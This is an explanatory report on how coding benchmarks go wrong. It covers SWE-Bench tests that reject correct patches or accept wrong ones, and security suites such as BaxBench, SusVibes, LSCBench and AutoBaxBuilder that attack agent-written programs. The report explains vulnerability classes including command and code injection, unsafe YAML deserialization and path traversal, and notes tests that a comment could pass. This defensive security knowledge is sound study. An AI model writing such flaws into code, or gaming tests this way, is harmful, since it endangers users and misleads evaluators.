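Datacurve's audit put the false rejection rate in SWE-Bench Pro at 24% and the false acceptance rate at 8.5%, both far above the rates for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, the company ran ten model configurations three times on 30 tasks from each benchmark and compared the tests' verdicts with a language model's.

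In one false rejection, the developers had reorganized a private helper function, but the agent wrote the same logic directly where the program needed it. The tests imported something that existed only in the developers' version, so the agent's solution failed.

The 24% is a share of all the attempts, not just of the correct programs. VentureBeat also gives a total error rate of 32% across all the attempts, which is about the sum of the 24% and the 8.5%. If 24% were a share of the correct programs and 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, the total would have to lie between the two. Because some of the attempts were wrong, the tests rejected more than 24% of the correct programs.

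The audit has two weaknesses. Datacurve sells training data and was promoting a rival benchmark, and the judge was a language model that could make mistakes. According to a page accompanying a talk by Datacurve engineer James Shi, the company's later technical report describes the figures as disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is more accurate than calling them error rates.

DeepSWE's tests have problems too. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all 113 reference solutions against their own tests soon after the release. Four (3.5%) failed, and they failed again when Kim reran each one by itself. The cause could have been a faulty task, an unreliable test or a change in the surrounding software. The failure rate is higher than the 1.1% false rejection rate that Datacurve reported for DeepSWE, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's audit and the later repairs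 support the general finding that SWE-Bench Pro often rejected correct programs, but Datacurve's exact rates have less support.

### Strict tests and lenient tests

Loosening a strict test can stop it from rejecting correct programs, but the looser test may also accept wrong ones. Aggarwal and Hu measured both effects. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests of flagged tasks, removing only requirements that the task description did not support. Each new version still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the developers' fix and patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then ran the looser tests on 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the fix itself. These patches came from the 30 leading submissions, and 61% of them passed.

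For comparison, the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers inspected a few patches from each, and in four of the tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed check had covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. If all of them were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, so the true gain is likely to be smaller.

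SWE-ABS's stricter tests, by contrast, lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points. The two errors may therefore largely cancel out in an average score. They won't cancel out for every model, since one may write more incomplete fixes and another may write more correct but unusual ones.

Which error matters more depends on how people use the tests. Developers often have a model try repeatedly until a program passes. Suppose 20% of its attempts are correct. A suite that rejects half the correct programs and every wrong one will pass about 10% of attempts, all of them correct. A suite that accepts every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones will pass 28% of attempts, but only 71% of those will be correct, however many attempts the model makes. The first suite is better for this purpose but worse for measuring the model, because it gives a success rate of 10%, which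 is further from the true 20% than the second suite's 28%.

Better-designed tests can sometimes accept more correct programs without accepting more incorrect ones. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), two agents wrote checks for the same Django repair. Both sets rejected all ten incorrect versions, but one also rejected all four correct versions because it allowed changes in only one part of the code. The example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such restrictions are.

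The usual advice, as in *Good Benchmarks* (2026), is to test only outward behaviour. Shi's talk on DeepSWE gives the example of runHook, a function that must run whatever code it is given, either immediately or after a delay. The tests call the function both ways and check that the code has run by the time the function finishes. They don't depend on how the function is organized inside. A test like this would have accepted a correct version of the diagram tool whatever its functions were named.

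Testing only outward behaviour would not have helped with the Django date, because the text that the function returns is outward behaviour. Tests that accept only one of several acceptable visible results, such as an exact message or a particular order, seem to be the more common problem. Of the 117 Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, 78 have tests of this kind, and the other 39 have tests that depend on how the developers wrote the fix.

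For those 78, the designer can add the missing requirement to the instruction. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they made each instruction state every behaviour that the tests check, but not how the developers implemented it. They accepted an edit only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, wrote a solution from the new text that passed the tests. When stating the requirement would have given away the solution, they dropped the task. Longer instructions are fairer, but they leave the model less to work out, and people who ask for software seldom specify every message and file name.

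Benchmarks can also judge more than test results. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects write criteria for whether they would accept a change. Each criterion has a weight, and a solution that fails an essential one scores zero. A sound solution that departs from the maintainer's preferences on a minor point gets partial credit, but correct work could still fail a badly chosen essential criterion. Shi has suggested combining tests with a language model's judgment in future versions of DeepSWE, so that the benchmark can accept a wider range of solutions to shorter instructions. The model's mistakes would then affect the scores.

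## How are serious security failures chosen for a suite?

Functional tests seldom reveal that a program is open to attack, so researchers measuring security have to choose attacks and write tests for them. They have based these on catalogues of known weaknesses, the kinds of application people often build, and vulnerabilities in real software. Each source leaves out some serious failures.

### Why ordinary tests miss security failures

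Functional tests usually use inputs that a normal user would send. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that receives a web address and a domain, such as example.com. The function should return the address if it belongs to the domain, and the domain's home page otherwise. An unsafe version checks only that the site's name ends with "example.com". It gives the right answer for music.example.com and for most unrelated sites, but anybody can register a different domain whose name ends in the same letters, and the function would send visitors there. The safe version requires either an exact match or a dot before the domain's name. A suite needs a test with a lookalike domain to distinguish the two versions.

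Adding more ordinary tests doesn't help much in finding security failures. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java service that the model Kimi-K3 wrote to import uploaded archives of YAML files, a text format for data. The model wrote 33 checks of its own, including one with a corrupt archive, which is unusual input but not designed to do harm. Its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The program read the files with the YAML library's default settings, which let an uploaded file choose what kinds of object the program creates, and attackers can often use this kind of flaw to run code.

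A test that checks only the program's answer can miss a security failure, even when the input is hostile. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's version of Django's password check that skips its usual work when an account has no usable password. The answer is correct, but it arrives measurably sooner, and an attacker can use the difference to work out which usernames exist. Security tests therefore often check more than the answer. Peng and colleagues also look at running time, invalid memory access and damage to data. *BaxBench* searches the program's database for passwords and other secrets stored without protection.

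### Starting from a list of weaknesses

The most common starting point is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, numbered catalogue of kinds of software flaw maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organization. CWE-94 is code injection, the flaw in the one-line calculator described earlier. CWE-78 is operating-system command injection, in which an attacker inserts extra instructions into a command the program sends to the operating system. MITRE also publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

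In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) used that year's list to test GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that completed code as programmers typed. They prepared three scenarios for each of 18 weaknesses. Each was a short, unfinished program that Copilot could complete with code that worked but was unsafe. In one, Copilot had to complete a web page that runs a network command on an address supplied by the visitor.

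The researchers left out the other seven weaknesses, mostly because their scanning tool could not detect them or because they lie in the design of a whole system. Two of the seven were missing authorization and cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another. They now rank fourth and third, respectively, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Code injection, which ranks tenth on the 2025 list, was not on the 2021 list, so none of the 54 scenarios tested for it.

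Pearce and colleagues took 28 of the 54 scenarios from the documentation of CodeQL, the scanning tool that checked most of the programs. They preferred these examples because they were ready to use with the tool, but this choice favoured flaws that CodeQL could already detect. The researchers took another nine scenarios from MITRE's examples and devised the remaining 17 themselves.

"Asleep at the Keyboard?" checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and did not check whether the program worked. A login function that resisted the targeted attack but stored passwords carelessly would count as safe, and so might a function that added a record when it should have deleted one. About 40% of the study's 1,689 programs were vulnerable, but each scenario invited a particular mistake, so Copilot's rate in everyday use could be quite different.

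*CWEval* also starts from documentation about weaknesses, but it tests the running program for both function and security. Its 119 tasks cover 31 weaknesses in five languages. Peng and colleagues required each specification to involve something an attacker could exploit, such as opening a file that a user has named. The specification also had to be clear enough that a model would rarely fail through misunderstanding, and could not hint that security mattered. Several of the Copilot scenarios had included instructions to do something "safely", which users who know little about security may not think to request.

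Each *CWEval* task comes with a safe solution and at least one unsafe one. All of them must pass the functional tests, but only the safe one may pass the security tests. This shows that a working program can have the flaw and that a programmer can avoid it without giving up functionality. But like the before-and-after check in SWE-bench, this check tries the tests on only one or a few wrong programs.

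The tasks are also very small, with solutions averaging about ten lines. The researchers removed outside libraries wherever they could, which made tasks easier to translate between languages. As a result, the 119 tasks include the same scenario in several languages, and they provide little evidence about flaws that arise when a program misuses a web framework or when several parts of an application interact.

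### Starting from an application

*BaxBench* began with web applications and then looked for ways to attack them. Each scenario had to describe something developers often build, be harder than writing a single function, and have at least one possible vulnerability. Developers also had to be able to build it correctly and securely in existing frameworks, because otherwise the task might be impossible to pass. *BaxBench* filtered a larger set of proposals down to 28 scenarios.

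For each scenario, security experts first listed the attacks they thought might work. They then used manual review and a commercial scanner to examine sample solutions written by people and by the 2024 model GPT-4o, and added and adjusted attacks based on what they found. The attacks use only the application's web interface and the files it leaves behind, so the same attacks can be used to test solutions in every framework. Examining a model's solutions should make the tests better at catching mistakes that models make, though a newer model may make different ones.

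The attacks cover 13 weaknesses, with an average of 3.3 per scenario. One of them, poor handling of exceptional conditions, is a broad category that appears in all 28 scenarios. Without it, the average is 2.3.

The table of scenarios lists code injection for Calculator, Monitor and ProductCatalog, and operating-system command injection for Compiler, ImageConverter, Monitor, PDFCat and PDFToText. Monitor, which reports on the programs running on a server, is in both groups. Seven of the 28 scenarios, or 98 of the 392 tasks, therefore test for at least one of these two code execution vulnerabilities.

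Some of this coverage depends on the instructions. PDFCat's instructions require the model to join PDF files with a command-line program, and those for ImageConverter, Monitor and PDFToText also mention command-line programs. If these instructions had recommended software libraries instead, fewer solutions would have passed a visitor's text to the operating system. FrameExtract, which takes still pictures from videos, also permits a command-line program, but the table lists no command injection for it. The experts may have judged that a visitor couldn't influence the command, or they may have overlooked the risk.

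### Starting from vulnerabilities in real software

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public record of specific vulnerabilities found in real software. When developers fix one, researchers can often get both the vulnerable and the fixed versions of the code, and sometimes a test that distinguishes them. Using these fixes resembles how SWE-bench uses bug fixes and has some of the same drawbacks.

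For their benchmark SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues collected about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes from the previous ten years, of which about 2,000 concerned Python projects. About 450 remained after they excluded projects for old versions of Python and fixes that had not changed any tests. Problems with building the tasks and running the software reduced the number to 200, and a review of the security tests left 186.

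To make a task, the researchers took the version of the project just before the fix and removed the feature that contained the flaw. A language model then described the missing feature without mentioning security, and the agent under evaluation had to write it. The project's older tests checked whether the feature worked, and the tests added with the fix checked whether it was secure. The code without the feature had to fail both sets of tests. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

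The tasks have an average of 67 functional tests, and in every case the vulnerable code had passed them all. Passing was a condition for inclusion, so this can't be used to estimate how often functional tests miss vulnerabilities, but it shows that a fairly large suite, written by developers who know the project, can miss one.

Tests written for a security fix can also be too narrow. Five software engineering experts reviewed the security tests for the 200 remaining tasks and found that 6.5% depended on the developers' particular solution. Another 44% checked the right property but might reject some safe alternatives. The experts revised such tests, and the final benchmark omits 14 tasks.

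### From 1,177 vulnerabilities to 150

LSCBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in October 2026, takes its public vulnerabilities from *CVE-Factory* (2026), a system that turns CVE records into runnable tasks. Few of these vulnerabilities were in Java, so five security experts added 100 Java scenarios based on vulnerabilities in their own companies' code. The researchers then removed more than half of the combined set.

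| Stage | Scenarios left |
|---|---|
| Public vulnerabilities considered | 1,177 |
| Weakness is in the Top 25, and the code suits all three task sizes | 536 |
| Hardest cases in each language, with every available weakness included | 226 |
| 100 Java scenarios added | 326 |
| New tests distinguish the vulnerable code from the repaired code | 315 |
| Tasks of all three sizes build and pass their first controls | 267 |
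| Specifications and tasks pass review | 254 |
| Reference solution passes and an empty solution fails | 247 |
| Experts' final choice | 150 |

Each scenario becomes three tasks, in which the agent fills in the affected functions, writes the affected files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project, usually up to 8,000 lines. The resulting 450 tasks cover only 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them public and 35 from the Java group.

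The researchers ranked the public cases by difficulty, averaging three percentile ranks for each: the number of files the fix changed, the number of lines it changed, and the size of the project. They reasoned that a larger fix is harder to get right and that a larger project gives the agent more to think about besides security. But neither the size of the fix nor the size of the project measures how much damage an attacker could do. A one-line flaw in a small program, like the Calculator's, would rank low however serious it was. The rule that every weakness had to appear in the suite will have kept some of these cases in.

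In the final selection, the experts balanced the languages and prioritised the weaknesses they considered most severe in each. Of the 150 scenarios in LSCBench, nine involve code injection, 12 involve operating-system command injection, and five involve a broader category of command injection. Together these 26 scenarios make up 17% of the benchmark, compared with seven scenarios, or 25%, in *BaxBench*. Other weaknesses in both benchmarks may also let an attacker run code, as the YAML example shows.

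### Tests that a comment could satisfy

The tests that LSCBench inherited from *CVE-Factory* were unsuitable. Wu and colleagues report that many of them checked the source text instead of the program's behaviour. Some searched a file for a keyword or an error message from the official fix, and some never loaded the project at all. A programmer could leave the vulnerability in place and still pass by adding the right comment, which in one case was a single line.

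The experts and an AI agent therefore rewrote the functional and security tests for all 226 public cases. The new security tests attack the program from outside and check what happens. The functional tests use the same route into the program, so a model can't pass by blocking that route. For 215 of the 226 cases, the new tests gave the right results on both the vulnerable and the repaired code.

Qwen3.8-Max, the agent that helped write the tests, is also one of the six models the benchmark evaluates. Its results fall in the middle of the group, and the researchers see no sign that it had an advantage. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model might overlook the same attack when writing a test as when writing a program. The experts' review should have reduced this risk.

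The researchers also tried to fool the new tests by pasting every line that the official fix adds into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs. This "narrated" version is exactly as unsafe as the original, so the security tests had to reject it. The reference solution had to pass both sets of tests.

An empty solution had to fail both sets. This control is needed because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. On eight of the 762 tasks that reached this stage, the empty solution did not fail as required, mostly because the service could not start, so the attacks had no effect. The researchers discarded the seven affected scenarios.

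They checked the specifications in a similar way. The agent that wrote them never saw the official fix. A second agent, which did see it, made sure that each statement was true of both the vulnerable and the repaired version, and the experts then reviewed every statement again. Without these checks, a specification might have revealed the fix or required the flaw. In the YAML example, the specification required the program to parse each file into a table of names and values, and left the choice of settings to the model.

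These controls are stricter than those of the earlier benchmarks, but each LSCBench scenario still targets only one vulnerability. A model could avoid that flaw, introduce a different one and pass. About 92% of the tasks in SusVibes also target a single weakness. BaxBench tries several kinds of attack on each program, so it is more likely to detect an unexpected flaw.

### Counting the most dangerous weaknesses

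Wu and colleagues compare benchmarks by how many of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2025 list each one includes. They also count weaknesses from a separate top ten, which MITRE compiles from vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

| Benchmark | Weaknesses, by its own count | Of the 2025 Top 25 | Of the ten in exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues | 18 | 13 | 7 |
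| *CWEval*, Peng and colleagues | 31 | 10 | 5 |
| *BaxBench* | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues | 79 | 16 | 6 |
| LSCBench, Wu and colleagues | 24 | 21 | 8 |

Four other benchmarks in the comparison cover between four and 13 of the Top 25. LSCBench leads partly because its experts chose the final scenarios to cover this list. The total number of weaknesses a benchmark covers is a poor guide to how many of the Top 25 it includes. SusVibes covers by far the most weaknesses but misses nine of the 25, six of which are memory errors that Python largely prevents.

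A weakness counts as covered even if only one scenario tests it. LSCBench has 18 scenarios for path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. It has only one for missing authorization, although that weakness ranks two places higher. *BaxBench* tests path traversal in ten scenarios and dangerous file uploads in one. SusVibes averages only about two and a half tasks per weakness. *BaxBench* acknowledges that the number of weaknesses is "an imperfect indicator" of coverage, because weaknesses differ in severity and can overlap.

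Overlapping categories also affect LSCBench's score. The four weaknesses it has no scenarios for are three kinds of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and the allocation of resources without limits. But it does have scenarios for out-of-bounds writes and uncontrolled resource consumption, which are broader names for much the same mistakes. MITRE added the buffer overflows to its list in 2025. That year it also stopped converting labels to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). This change probably explains the new entries. If so, LSCBench lost three points because MITRE changed how it labels weaknesses.

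An old benchmark's coverage can also change when the list is updated, even though its tests stay the same. The scenarios by Pearce and colleagues cover 18 of the 25 weaknesses on the 2021 list and 13 of the 25 on the 2025 list. *BaxBench* covers nine weaknesses on the 2024 list and nine on the 2025 list, though the two sets differ.

The count also doesn't reflect how good the tests are. Wu and colleagues inspected some of the scoring code from other benchmarks. In SALLM, a benchmark of short Python programs, they found a file-deletion test that checks for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists. A program could delete the file, report the error and pass. In the comparison, a weakness covered by a test like this counts as much as one tested with a realistic attack.

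### What a severity ranking leaves out

MITRE's ranking combines how often a weakness occurs with how severe its consequences are:

score = 100 × frequency × severity

Frequency is the number of CVE records that list the weakness as a cause, rescaled so that the rarest weakness gets 0 and the most common gets 1. Severity is the average of those records' scores on a standard scale, rescaled the same way. The 2025 ranking used 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025.

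Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, a rare weakness scores low however much harm it does. A weakness with the highest possible severity and a frequency of 0.01 scores 1, while one with a frequency and severity of 0.5 scores 25. MITRE intends this because it doesn't want the list to highlight mistakes that developers seldom make. That is sensible for a list meant to guide programmers, but it makes the ranking a poor basis for choosing tests of rare and serious failures.

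The ranking doesn't measure how often attackers use a weakness, either. For each entry, the MITRE list also gives the number of exploited vulnerabilities, taken from a catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Operating-system command injection ranks ninth but has 20 exploited vulnerabilities, more than any other entry. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people view, ranks first and has seven. Missing authentication ranks 21st and has 11. Seven of the 25 entries have none, including those in third and fourth place.

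Choosing scenarios by exploitation would therefore give more weight to code execution, but there is much less evidence to base the choice on. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* counts only 182 exploited vulnerabilities from that year. The weakness in 11th place had four records, and MITRE ends the list at ten because a single record can change the order beyond that point.

MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* notes that the full ranking contains 571 weaknesses, and that those just below the Top 25 can also become severe. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025), Cory Michal, a security officer at AppOmni, argues that the Top 25 should have included insufficiently protected credentials, and points to recent breaches at software companies. *BaxBench* tests for this weakness in five scenarios, but a count of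 the Top 25 weaknesses it covers would leave this one out. LSCBench, which took its public cases only from the Top 25, has no scenario for it.

The labels behind the ranking are also uncertain. MITRE flagged 9,468 of the records, about a quarter, as possibly having a wrong or overly general label. The organizations that issued those records confirmed or corrected 2,459 of them, and MITRE reviewed only part of the rest.

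### Vulnerabilities without a public record

A vulnerability gets a CVE record only if somebody discovers it and an organization publishes it, which favours widely used software that outsiders can examine. Many people use language models to write small programs for themselves or their employers, and flaws in such programs seldom reach a public list. The 35 Java scenarios in LSCBench help a little because they come from vulnerabilities in companies' own code. But they reflect what a few companies happened to find, and outsiders can't easily judge how typical they are.

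Old vulnerabilities also reflect mistakes that people made, and a model may make different ones. When an agent rewrites a feature from SusVibes, the tests mainly check whether it has repeated the original developer's mistake. Zhao and colleagues say their tests may be insufficient and do not claim to cover every kind of attack. Experts who study programs written by models, as they did for BaxBench, are better placed to spot new mistakes.

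Some fixes are also hard to turn into tasks. SusVibes and LSCBench both remove existing code and ask a model to write it again, but if a fix only adds code, there may be nothing suitable to remove. LSCBench can often remove the function that surrounds the addition, but it excludes the case if there is no enclosing function or other block. This makes it harder to include programs whose main fault is a missing protection. Pearce and colleagues had a similar difficulty in 2021 and excluded missing authorization because it usually comes from a system's design rather than a particular coding error.

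## Which security failures do these suites find, and which do they miss?

Wu and colleagues gave six coding agents one attempt at each of the 450 tasks in LSCBench. The agents had no internet access, and the instructions described only what each program should do. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs passed the functional tests, but the highest secure pass rate was 25.1%.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed functional and security tests | Working programs that resisted the attacks |
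|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest secure pass rate, so someone choosing a model by functional tests alone would have picked the one whose working code was most often vulnerable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's working programs were about as secure as GLM-5.3's, but fewer of its programs worked.

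An agent that avoided a vulnerability in one task often introduced it in another. Claude Fable 5 passed the tasks of all three sizes for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent wrote a program that both worked and was secure.

The effect of task size on security varied by agent. GPT-5.6-Sol's secure pass rate rose from 20.0% when it filled in missing functions to 30.7% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project, but three of the other agents did worse on the larger tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function may lead an agent to recreate the original, vulnerable version. Security experts who read 120 failed attempts also found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including its flaw, so memorization can lower a model's score on LSCBench, unlike on SWE-bench, where memorizing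 a fix raises it.

Earlier benchmarks found a similar gap between working code and secure code. In BaxBench's first results, from early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best functional score, 60%, and o3-mini had the best secure pass rate, 35%. Attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. On SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues found that an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. These figures don't show a trend because the benchmarks use different tasks. LSCBench uses cases chosen to be hard, so its low scores don't show that newer models write less secure code.

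### Rates by kind of weakness

LSCBench groups its weaknesses into eight families. The table pools the results of all six agents.

| Family | Scenarios | Passed functional tests | Passed functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
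| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from received data, which is dangerous if the sender can choose the objects. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something on their behalf.

Agents did best on memory safety, where the protection is often a line or two next to the faulty code. One task involved an image library that crashed on files with an empty list of references. Five of the six agents wrote a loop that handled an empty list, apparently out of ordinary good practice. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a loop that didn't check for an empty list, much like the original vulnerable code.

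The average for injection includes very different results for two kinds of code execution vulnerability. Agents wrote working programs that resisted operating-system command injection in 34.7% of attempts (75 of 216), but did the same for code injection in only 4.9% (8 of 162). In another 136 of those 162 attempts, the program worked but let an attacker inject code.

Command injection is often simple to prevent, but functional tests can miss it. In one task, a Java service runs a system command that includes settings stored by users. Four agents passed the parts of the command to the operating system as a list, which stops a stored setting from becoming an extra instruction. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts into a single string and passed it to a command shell, which would run any instruction hidden in a setting. All six versions passed the same 12 functional tests.

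The code injection rate depends heavily on the scenario. In *BaxBench*'s first results, the share of working programs that had this flaw rounded to zero for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but was 81% for the small model Qwen2.5 7B. Some models from early 2025 had therefore learned to avoid the flaw in programs like the one-line calculator. The much newer agents still produced it in nearly all of the nine LSCBench scenarios, which come from mistakes developers made in real projects.

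### The importer that passed 14 functional tests

The YAML importer that Kimi-K3 wrote also has a code execution vulnerability, but LSCBench counts it under deserialization. The service saves an application's settings as an archive of files and can load these archives.

Kimi-K3 worked carefully. It read eleven related files, wrote a 207-line class, and found a way to compile the project offline. Its own checks then showed that the service would report a corrupt archive as a successful import of zero entries. It rewrote that part and increased its checks from 27 to 33. All 33 passed, as did all 14 hidden functional tests.

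Each of the four hidden security tests uploaded an archive with instructions for the YAML library to create objects the attacker chose. Three of the attacks created a file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact another machine. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe mode, which blocks such objects, and their programs passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's program did not compile.

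None of Kimi-K3's 33 checks used hostile input, so even a long list of passing checks is weak evidence of security when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the checks.

### Rules that the instructions leave out

The two families at the bottom of the table depend on policies that the instructions never state, such as which data a service may reveal or which addresses it may contact. One task comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models. LocalAI can install a model from an address the user supplies, and that address can point to a file on the server's own disk. The developers' fix allows this only for files inside the models folder, but none of the six agents added that restriction. GPT-5.6-Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests.

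The SWE-bench audits counted it as a fault when functional tests required something the instructions left out. Security tests are designed to do this, because users seldom ask for protection against attacks. That seems fair when a competent developer would see the danger, as with a server that lets a stranger download any of its files. It is less clearly fair for information exposure, where the developer has to know which data is private. Only one of the 144 attempts at those tasks passed both the functional and the security tests. The reference solutions prove that a secure program exists, but not that anyone could work out from the instructions which data to protect. Some of these failures may therefore be partly due to the tasks.

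### Adding a sentence about security

Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's secure pass rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2% and Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0% to 37.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. Functional scores changed by at most 3.2 points.

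The one-sentence reminder did not mention any weakness or remedy, so the first three agents must already have been able to avoid many of the flaws they had been introducing. With the reminder, their secure pass rates reached about 50% for deserialization, path handling and memory safety. Their rates for information exposure and request forgery remained among the lowest. Either the agents still did not account for what the service should refuse to do, or the instructions gave them too little information.

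*BaxBench* tried both a general security reminder and a list of the specific weaknesses the tests would look for. Among working Calculator programs, the share open to code injection fell from 46% to 23% with the reminder and to 4% with the list. In the Monitor scenario, the share open to command injection fell from 37% to 29% with the reminder and to 15% with the list. Few developers could write such a list in advance, and using it generally reduced the number of programs that worked. Hints also lowered functional scores on SusVibes, by about seven points.

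Asking an agent to test the security of its own code gives mixed results. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2026) compared a single answer to a prompt containing a security reminder with an agent that could run code and was told to write its own security tests. On *BaxBench*'s tests, using the agent raised GPT-5's secure pass rate from 52% to 59% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 54%.

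### Having a model write the attacks

AutoBaxBuilder uses a language model to write scenarios like those in *BaxBench*, along with the functional tests and attacks. Doing this by hand takes experts about three hours per scenario. The system takes about two hours and costs about $4, plus 15 minutes for a person to check the result.

GPT-5 first invents a web service and writes its specification. Four models, including GPT-5, then each write a solution, which gives the system programs to try its tests on. GPT-5 lists the requirements and writes a functional test for each one.

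When a solution fails a test, either the solution or the test could be wrong. GPT-5 first repairs the solutions using their error logs, without seeing the test code, so it can't adjust a solution to suit a faulty test. It then compares the results across all the solutions to decide whether to change the test or the solutions. The system discards the scenario unless at least one solution passes every test after these changes.

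To create the attacks, GPT-5 looks for possible weaknesses in the specification and in each working solution, then writes an attack for each weakness and tries it on a solution. To check the attack, GPT-5 makes a second version of that solution, repairing the flaw if the solution has it and introducing it if not. It works from a description of the weakness, without seeing the attack's code, and the second version must still pass the functional tests. The system keeps the attack if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one. Otherwise GPT-5 revises it, and the system drops it if it still doesn't work after five rounds.

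### The same 28 scenarios with new tests

Von Arx and colleagues compared the system with human experts by having it write new tests and attacks for *BaxBench*'s 28 scenarios. They then ran the old and new suites on the same programs, written by models released in 2025 or earlier.

The functional tests gave the same result for 80.9% of the programs. Some of the disagreements revealed mistakes in the experts' tests. One test, for a service that turns images into an animation, used the wrong unit for the frame durations that a software library reports, so it failed the programs that set the duration correctly and passed a few that set it wrongly.

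With the new attacks, more than twice as many programs were marked insecure. In 11 scenarios, the new attacks tested for the same vulnerability as the experts' attacks, but more thoroughly. For an image-sharing service, for example, the experts had uploaded one kind of malicious file, and the system added two others. In six scenarios, the new attacks covered additional weaknesses. They tested for command injection in FileSearch, FrameExtract and ZipToTxt, where, according to von Arx and colleagues, the experts had tested only for path traversal.

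The command injection test for FrameExtract caught 11 of 96 working programs, so the experts had missed a real risk. The tests for the other two scenarios caught none of 174 and none of 40. Those two tests still add coverage, since a future model might write a vulnerable program, but they did not contribute to the higher count.

We can't learn much about code execution from the higher count, because the weakness the new tests flagged most often was poor input validation, a broad category that includes much less serious flaws. On the Calculator, their input validation test rejected 62% of 222 working programs and their command injection test rejected 3%. The results list no test for code injection, which the experts had found in 46% of working Calculator programs, though those programs came from a partly different group of models. The new suite may reject many of the same dangerous programs,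 but those rejections don't show that an attacker could run code on them.

The choice of programming language also affects which attacks the system finds. GPT-5 normally develops its attacks on Python solutions. When von Arx and colleagues used JavaScript solutions instead, the tests found command injection in 5% of working programs and code injection in 4%. With Python solutions, both figures rounded to zero. The JavaScript solutions to the Compiler scenario could use a built-in function for running system commands, which GPT-5 could then attack.

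### What the generated attacks missed

Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, AutoBaxBuilder's attacks missed 164 programs that the experts' attacks caught. The most common flaw they missed was storing passwords or similar secrets without adequate protection. AutoBaxBuilder gives GPT-5 tools for reading the program's database, but GPT-5 never suggested searching it for such secrets, as the experts' tests do.

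GPT-5 failed to identify the underlying weakness in only 9% of the 164 misses. In 74%, it wrote an attack for the weakness, but the system discarded it because it did not reliably separate safe programs from vulnerable ones within the allowed rounds. The filter for bad attacks therefore also removed some that could have become good ones. In the remaining cases, the system kept the attack, but it did not work on that particular program.

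A suite that combined the experts' attacks with GPT-5's would have caught more flaws than either set did alone. The experts tended to miss extra routes into a program, while GPT-5 missed a flaw that was visible only in the stored data.

### How reliable are the attacks?

One of the researchers read all 71 attacks the system wrote for the 28 scenarios and judged only one unsound, meaning it could report a vulnerability that wasn't there. Separately, the researchers describe attacks meant to exhaust a server's memory as often spurious in both suites.

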